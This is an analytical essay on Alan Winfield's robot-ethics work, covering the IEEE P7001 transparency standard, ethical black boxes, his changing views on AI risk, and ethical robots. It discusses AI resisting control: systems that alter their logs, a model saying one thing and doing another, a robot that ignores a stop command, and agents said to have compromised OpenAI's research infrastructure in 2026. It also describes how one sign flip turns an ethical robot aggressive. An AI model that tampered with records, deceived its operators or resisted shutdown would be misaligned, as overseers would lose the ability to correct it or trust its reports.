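Before or during a product's design, companies can use P7001 to write a *system transparency specification*, which sets out the levels the product should reach. They can also use it to carry out a *system transparency assessment* of an existing product, to find out which levels it reaches.

To illustrate a specification, Winfield and colleagues invent nextVac, a maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell a model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. After visiting sites and talking to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, the company draws up these requirements:

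| Group | Levels | What nextVac will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | A machine-like appearance, lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its testing, and a simulation of the robot |
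| Accident investigators | 3 | A data log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, a BS 8611 risk assessment, a process for ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these |

The robot has only a few behaviours, and its lights and sounds indicate which one is under way. Users don't need to question it, so nextVac leaves out levels 3 and 4 for them. The company stops at level 3 for investigators for a similar reason, since the robot does few things and does not learn. Certifiers get a simulation as well as the usual documents, in a sector with stricter safety rules than the home. The level for lawyers is the highest, partly because nextVac already has certified quality management and ethical governance. Winfield and colleagues see a benefit in making a company explain why it has left a level out. Once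 nextVac has a first product design, it carries out an ethical risk assessment and revises the design until it is feasible and addresses the risks and the transparency needs.

They then assess the teddy bear again. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for each of the other groups. These results assume its makers have added the data recorder the risk assessment called for. But level 2 for lawyers requires only that the company has carried out an ethical risk assessment and can hand it over, so a company could ignore the advice to remove the child-minder function and still get the same levels.

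### The ethical black box

Winfield calls the robot's data recorder an "ethical black box", after the flight recorder in an aircraft. He and Marina Jirotka argued for it in a 2017 conference paper, and Winfield and colleagues call this kind of recorder essential in autonomous systems.

Suppose nextVac's robot knocks over a patient in a corridor. A level 1 recording might show that she had just stepped out of a doorway. The level 2 log would show whether the sensors detected her and whether the motors received a signal to brake. At level 3, investigators could also see that the robot had decided to steer around her when it should have stopped. At level 4, they might learn that it had mistaken her for a trolley. A faulty sensor, a faulty brake and a classification error need different repairs, and different people may be responsible for them. The company can also use the record to correct every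 other robot of the same model. Winfield and colleagues based this approach on air accident investigation.

The higher levels were hard to reach in 2021. Level 3 requires a standard log format, which did not yet exist for robots in general. Level 4 requires access to processes inside the control system that its programming interface would not normally expose. The draft describes the recorder only in very general terms and leaves the details to designers.

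A recorder can also threaten privacy, especially in a child's bedroom. Winfield and Winkle therefore propose that the bear store its data securely inside its body and keep only the most recent few hours. That should be enough to investigate a fall, but it would be of little use for psychological harm that built up over months, although they intend the recorder to help with psychological harm too.

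### Neural networks and false confidence

It would be fairly easy to record the reasons for a decision by Winfield's ethical robot, since the log could store the score of each simulated action. A neural network has no comparable list of options and reasons. Its makers can record every number inside it and still not know why it produced a particular answer. The working group discussed whether such a system counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand how it behaves as a whole. Winfield and colleagues leave the question open.

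They argue that assessing a learning system is still worthwhile, especially if the assessment shows how little anyone can explain. This is a good answer for a hospital deciding what to buy, but it is less helpful to an investigator after an accident, who has a log of what the system did but no explanation of why it did it.

An explanation can also make matters worse. An explanation generated by the system is an interpretation of events and may introduce its own errors or bias. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people over-confident in a model. People could therefore trust a care robot more than they should if it gives fluent answers to "why did you just do that?"

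Explaining a system accurately does not make it safe. A loan program that is biased against some applicants is still biased if that bias is fully documented. Winfield and colleagues value transparency because people need it to find out what went wrong and to hold someone accountable, and they expect a separate risk assessment to identify the harms. They also warn that too much openness can compromise security or reveal personal information.

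The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can choose low levels or ignore it. In his article on ethical standards, Winfield wrote that licensing authorities might make P7001 compulsory, along with P7009, a standard for fail-safe design in the same series. He and his colleagues also hoped that others would write more precise versions for particular fields, such as healthcare or driverless cars.

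### Use since publication

IEEE 7001-2021 came out in March 2022, despite the year in its name. IEEE (2021) lists it as an active standard and offers the text free through its GET programme. OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021* is the standard's entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) is its entry in a European database of technical standards, which files it under "Citiverse", a European Union heading for virtual models of cities. These entries make the standard easier to find, but they do not show that any manufacturer has assessed a product against it.

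IEEE also runs a certification programme for the ethics of AI systems. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents 7001 as a complement to it. But the programme has its own transparency criteria, which IEEE (2022) arranges in up to three levels, while 7001 has five levels above zero. A product with an IEEE transparency certificate may therefore not have been assessed against 7001.

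The European Union's AI Act gives companies a stronger reason to document their systems, but following an IEEE standard does not prove that they comply with the law. Only harmonised European standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give a company a legal presumption of compliance. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, therefore describes IEEE's documents as stepping stones. A company that has already produced logs, test records and risk assessments for 7001 might have less work, but would still have to check them against the Act.

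### A system that resists control

The working group did not account for AGI, and Winfield and colleagues expected later revisions to deal with such advances if necessary. But the standard already covers chatbots and other software, so it is fair to ask how much it would help with a system that worked against its operators.

The requirements for safety certifiers would probably help most. At the higher levels, certifiers can see the source code and the origin of the training data and repeat the maker's tests, so they could find a problem before release. The recorder would help afterwards. If agents compromise a company's research infrastructure, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, investigators need a reliable account of what the agents did and in what order. However, a capable system might alter the log, and the draft describes the recorder only in general terms, without specifying how to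 prevent this. A recorder is also useful only if people can still read it and act on what they find.

A user could ask a level 4 system what it would do if someone tried to switch it off. Winfield's ethical robot could answer by running the same simulation it uses to choose its actions, so the answer would be informative about its behavior. A language model might describe one course of action and then take another. The standard's definition rules out dishonest information, but an assessor could confirm that a system has the function for answering such questions without confirming that its answers are true. Checking the answers would require independent tests of what the system does.

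A team doing an ethical risk assessment could include resistance to shutdown as a hazard. It might then decide not to give the system a dangerous capability at all, as Winfield and Winkle did with the child-minder function. This works only if the team thinks of the hazard and takes it seriously. A team that shared Winfield's view of superintelligence and graded risks by likelihood alone would rank this one near the bottom.

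The levels in P7001 cover the information a system provides and don't limit what it may do. A robot that ignored a command to stop, but recorded this perfectly, would score as well as one that stopped. The recommendation that a system accept shutdown comes instead from Bourgon and Mallah's committee, in the AGI section of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

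## Did his view of the risks change after 2014?

Winfield has hardly changed his mind about superintelligence since 2014, but he has become much more worried about the AI already in use. He has also changed his mind twice about ethical robots.

His later remarks on superintelligence come from several sources. Robohub published his opening statement for a British Academy debate in May 2017. That September, euRobotics, an association that promotes European robotics research, quoted him in a press release for an emergency-robot tournament. The book chapter followed in 2019. UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements* is an undated interview he gave after Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, spoke out about the dangers of AI in 2023. The latest is the Swindon talk.

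| When | On superintelligence or robots out of control | What worried him more |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | "a fantasy", perhaps interesting in the pub | Unfair or unexplained decisions, privacy, unsafe driverless cars, who gets the wealth |
| September 2017 | "no real risk" of robots out of control; smarter-than-human robots could be hundreds of years away | Jobs, privacy and war |
| April 2019 | "while not impossible, is improbable" | Climate change, inequality and bioterrorism |
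| About 2023 | "not worried" that AI systems are becoming more intelligent than humans | Fake text, audio and video; the carbon cost of large models |
| June 2025 | No existential threat from AI itself | Energy and water use, hidden labour, harmful chatbots, crime |

The middle column shows no steady trend. Winfield was blunt in front of an audience and more careful in a long essay, so the setting probably explains the wording better than the date does. The chapter also reuses much of what he wrote in 2014, so its milder tone is weak evidence that he had softened by 2019. In it, he goes further than in his talks by referring readers to the section on AGI and superintelligence in *Ethically Aligned Design*.

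His reasons varied more than his conclusion. In September 2017 he accepted that future robots could be smarter and more autonomous than people, but said they would "still be machines designed by humans, for humans" and therefore under control. This argument is weaker than the ones in his chapter, because the designers in Bostrom's scenario also build their machine for human purposes, and the trouble starts when they give it the wrong goal.

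In 2025 Winfield answered "No" to the question of whether AI is an existential threat, but he offered hardly any argument. He first described the position of the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards that would stop their own companies from building AGI and allow only "tool AI" that is guaranteed to be safe. Winfield found Tegmark's promise of global prosperity rather optimistic. He added that he feared human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence, but Tegmark's fears include stupid people in charge of a very capable machine.

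### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the institute listed Winfield among the prominent signatories. The list also included Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy, who had helped write the AGI section of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

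The letter asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. So Winfield signed a letter that treated as serious a danger he had called a fantasy six years earlier.

He signed for other reasons. In the university interview he said he wanted to call out the dangers of the new systems, and he named fakes and carbon emissions. He thought the systems had "no understanding whatsoever of the outputs they generate". He could agree with much of the letter, which also objects to machine-made propaganda and asks for new regulators, audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic material. Winfield had wanted machines to be recognisable as machines since the five principles of 2011.

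His signature is still evidence that he had changed his mind about what should be done. In 2017 he said that people should be "optimistic rather than fearful" and that robotics and AI needed some rather dull safety engineering. Six years later he was asking companies to pause their most advanced work. A pause would slow the approach to superintelligence whatever its supporters' motives, so he and the people he had called doomsayers now supported the same policy.

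He also called on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other developers to use existing tools for risk assessment, audit and transparency, and to prove, if they could, that their technology was safe. He mentioned the transparency standard by number.

Two other public statements would be a better test of his views on extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a signature would be hard to attribute to concern about fake videos. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a later Future of Life Institute letter on superintelligence, which five Nobel laureates signed. It is not known whether Winfield signed either statement, declined, or was never invited.

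There is also no known statement by him on superintelligence from 2026. He appeared on a podcast that March, but its subject, according to Robohub, was new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics. A discussion of his own work doesn't show what he now thinks of Bostrom's.

### "Why we should all be worried"

In the 2017 debate on whether AI poses a threat to society, Winfield answered "No" and then listed things to worry about in "present day rather unintelligent AIs", such as whether a loan program respects people's rights. By 2025 he was expressing worry in the title of his talk, and his "No" applied only to an existential threat. The two answers are consistent, but his emphasis had shifted from reassurance to alarm. The shift probably began before ChatGPT, since he based the 2025 talk on a shorter one from June 2019.

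Much of the talk is about work that AI users never see. Contractors tag recorded speech for voice assistants and label objects in pictures for driverless cars. Others vet violent and abusive posts for social media companies, and some of them develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. They typically earned $28,800 a year when Winfield collected the figures. Winfield, who calls himself an AI insider, said the extent of this human supply chain had been "a big revelation" to him.

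He used the same examples to argue that AI was creating many jobs, though bad ones, rather than causing the job losses people feared. The examples show that new jobs exist, but they do not support his claim about job losses, because he gave no figure for the jobs that AI had removed or that employers had stopped filling.

The harms to users were more recent. He mentioned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.ai chatbot, and criminals who demand ransoms with faked audio of a "kidnapped" child. In the earlier interview, after seeing a first report of such a ransom call, he had said he feared there would be more. Lawyers had also submitted court papers citing invented cases, which he blamed on poor training or naivety.

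### The energy figures

Winfield's energy comparison contains a large mistake. He told the Swindon audience that the 170 kilocalories Lee Sedol burned in his two-hour match against AlphaGo came to "about 1 Watt", while the machine consumed about 50,000 watts. The conversion should be:

170 kilocalories ≈ 711,000 joules

711,000 joules ÷ 7,200 seconds ≈ 99 watts

So AlphaGo drew about 500 times as much power as Sedol. In his chapter, Winfield says 50,000 times, which is what one gets by dividing 50,000 watts by the mistaken 1 watt, so the error probably dates from 2019 or earlier. Readers can catch it using the chapter's own figure for an average person, around 2,000 Calories a day, which is about 97 watts and implies that Sedol was using no more energy than anyone else.

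A ratio of 500 still supports his point that the machine needed far more energy than the man, especially since he left out the energy used to train it. But his error exaggerated the gap a hundredfold, in a talk where he asked AI companies to be honest about energy.

He also repeated a prediction by Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and material effects, that training generative AI would soon take more energy than all of Japan uses. That looks much too high. Japan uses well over 10 exajoules a year. Even 30 training runs drawing 10 gigawatts each all year, a size that developers might reach by the end of the decade, would use less than that.

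### The Paris conference

In February 2025 Winfield attended the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the OECD hosted in Paris just before a summit of governments. Hinton gave a keynote, and Winfield and his Oxford colleague Pericle Salvini presented their work on accident investigation. In *Professor of Robot Ethics, Alan Winfield, attends Paris conference*, Winfield (2025) wrote that he was very pleased by the strong consensus for regulation supported by standards.

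The conference ended with a ten-point call to action. The fifth point includes mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for. He was disappointed only that the text did not explicitly mention the need to reduce AI's energy use.

Incident reporting follows from his idea of an ethical black box. A recorder helps the people who investigate one accident, but other companies learn from it only if somebody has to report what happened. In Swindon he recommended a public database of AI incidents and pointed out its weakness, which is that volunteers compile it from press reports. Accidents and near misses that never reach the press are missing. In September 2025 Winfield returned to the subject on the social network Bluesky, where he welcomed a new Act that lets companies and the public report "potential critical safety incidents". In November he was pleased to see a British bill on AI regulation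 reach its third reading in the House of Lords, after which he thought it should become law. (It would first have to pass the House of Commons.)

Mandatory reporting might be his most useful proposal for the danger he dismisses. If an AI system evaded its operators' controls and they caught it in time, other developers would want to know about the near miss. The comparison with aviation is limited, though, because investigators made flying safer by studying crashes, and nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterwards. Reporting would help with such a risk only if smaller failures came first and people acted on them.

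### Ethical robots

After building the ethical robot that he had once thought impossible, Winfield came to doubt that anyone should put such machines to use.

The design started from an everyday case. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably stop them, and you can do that only because you can predict what will happen if you don't. Winfield's team gave the robot the same ability with a "consequence engine", an on-board simulator that tries out each possible action. It contains models of the world and its physics, the robot, and others nearby, along with an exact copy of the robot's control program. It runs alongside the normal controller and changes the choice of action when its predictions make that necessary.

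The scores show how the rule works. A collision counts as 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the robot prefers the lowest combined score. Suppose, for illustration, that it can stand still or step into the person's path:

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step in | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Winfield noticed that when the robot steps in, its behaviour matches Asimov's First Law, including the clause that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. His team ran the rescue trials with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and later used NAO robots, small humanoids.

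The team could have stopped the robot from dithering between two people in danger by making it stick to its first choice. But then it might have ignored the other person if their danger suddenly became more urgent.

Winfield presented the work at the World Economic Forum in 2016. According to Robohub's *Could we make a moral machine?* (2016), he opened with the question in that title. He did not think the robot understood ethics. In *How to build an ethical robot* (Hutt, 2016), he calls it "an ethical zombie", which behaves well because its makers programmed it to. He also asked whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are morally compelled to do so.

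Within months he had a reason to doubt it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argued that the field had an inherent limitation. Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague in Bristol, had set up two NAO robots so that one helped the other, which stood in for a person. A very simple change to the helpful robot's logic made it competitive or aggressive. To make it aggressive, Vanderelst only had to reverse the sign of one value.

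In the illustration above, one wrong sign is enough to reverse the robot's choice. If the program subtracts the danger to the person instead of adding it, standing still scores 0 − 10 = −10 and stepping in scores 4 − 4 = 0. The robot still picks the lowest total, so it now stands still and lets the person fall. It needs the same skill at prediction in both cases.

In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield warned that a dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable customers, much as Volkswagen had cheated in its diesel emissions tests. He saw no technical remedy, but he thought that fear for their reputation would deter companies and that standards would help. He also warned that if a robot had adjustable ethics settings, a user or engineer might choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. Makers could prevent that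 by making the settings permanent.

Hacking worried Winfield most. An attacker who gained access to the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. Makers could encrypt the rules, or have each car check them against a secure server and run without them if the check failed, but he doubted that this would stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys. He wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and "Now I'm not so sure." The title of his 2025 talk on the subject includes the words "why we probably shouldn't", which suggests he still has those doubts.

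Attackers can hack ordinary cars too, as he acknowledged. He argues that explicit ethics make a robot's behaviour depend on a few rules, which makes the robot much easier to turn into a weapon. This is plausible, since a machine that can predict how people get hurt already has most of what an attacker needs. But he did not estimate how many people such robots would save, and driverless cars without ethical rules will fail to prevent some accidents that they could have prevented with them. His case is strongest for large fleets of vehicles, where one break-in could affect thousands of machines, and much weaker for a single robot in a care home.

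Vanderelst's experiment also bears on Winfield's September 2017 reassurance. People had designed that robot for people, yet one wrong sign made it harmful. Winfield mostly discussed how a malicious person might exploit this weakness. Bostrom worries that well-meaning designers could make a similar mistake in a machine too capable for them to correct.

### His forecasts so far

Winfield's best-known forecast is that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029, which is about three years away. He also extended the forecast to 2039 and 2049. The 2049 forecast was bold when he made it, because the median expert in a survey cited in the chapter gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving during the 2040s.

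The reasons behind the forecast have held up poorly for software. In a 2018 talk, summarised in Robohub's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2018), Winfield suggested that the most advanced AI in the world might be Google's search engine. He excluded AlphaGo because it could only play Go. As elsewhere, he treated transfer of learning as the mark of AGI and compared the remaining gap to the one between current spacecraft engines and warp drive.

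Eight years later, one language model can translate, write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical scan. OpenAI's research agents still have uneven abilities, so they are not human-equivalent in Winfield's sense. But AI has moved closer to that standard, while spacecraft engines have come no closer to warp drive. Winfield had also expected progress to need whole new theories of intelligence, but developers got this far without one.

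The risk from these systems depends on what they can do, whether or not they have minds. Winfield might reply, as he did in the interview, that they understand nothing, but in 2014 he conceded that a robot as smart as a human would not have to be conscious.

His forecasts about physical robots have held up better. In 2018 he said that computers had played expert chess for over 20 years, while nobody could build a robot that would go into your kitchen and make you a cup of tea. Robots have improved since then. In August 2026 Robohub reported the first eleven-a-side football match between humanoids, and Starship's delivery robots find their own way along streets and pavements. But these machines do particular jobs. According to a September Robohub article, *Ann Droid*, a BBC series featuring a care robot, exaggerates what robots can currently do, although researchers are already testing some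 of the technology.

In 2017 Winfield guessed that robots as capable as C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars* might arrive by the end of the century. Software can already do much of C-3PO's work as an interpreter, but a body that can move around as his does is proving harder to build, much as Winfield expected when he wrote that intelligence depends on having a body. He also predicted in 2017 that ethical robots would take a long time to reach everyday use, and in 2025 he reported that there were still none in the real world.

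However, being right about bodies does not make Winfield right about danger. In 2017, his only reason for seeing no real risk of losing control was that people design machines for people. That was also true of the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, and they had no bodies. OpenAI's staff did regain control.
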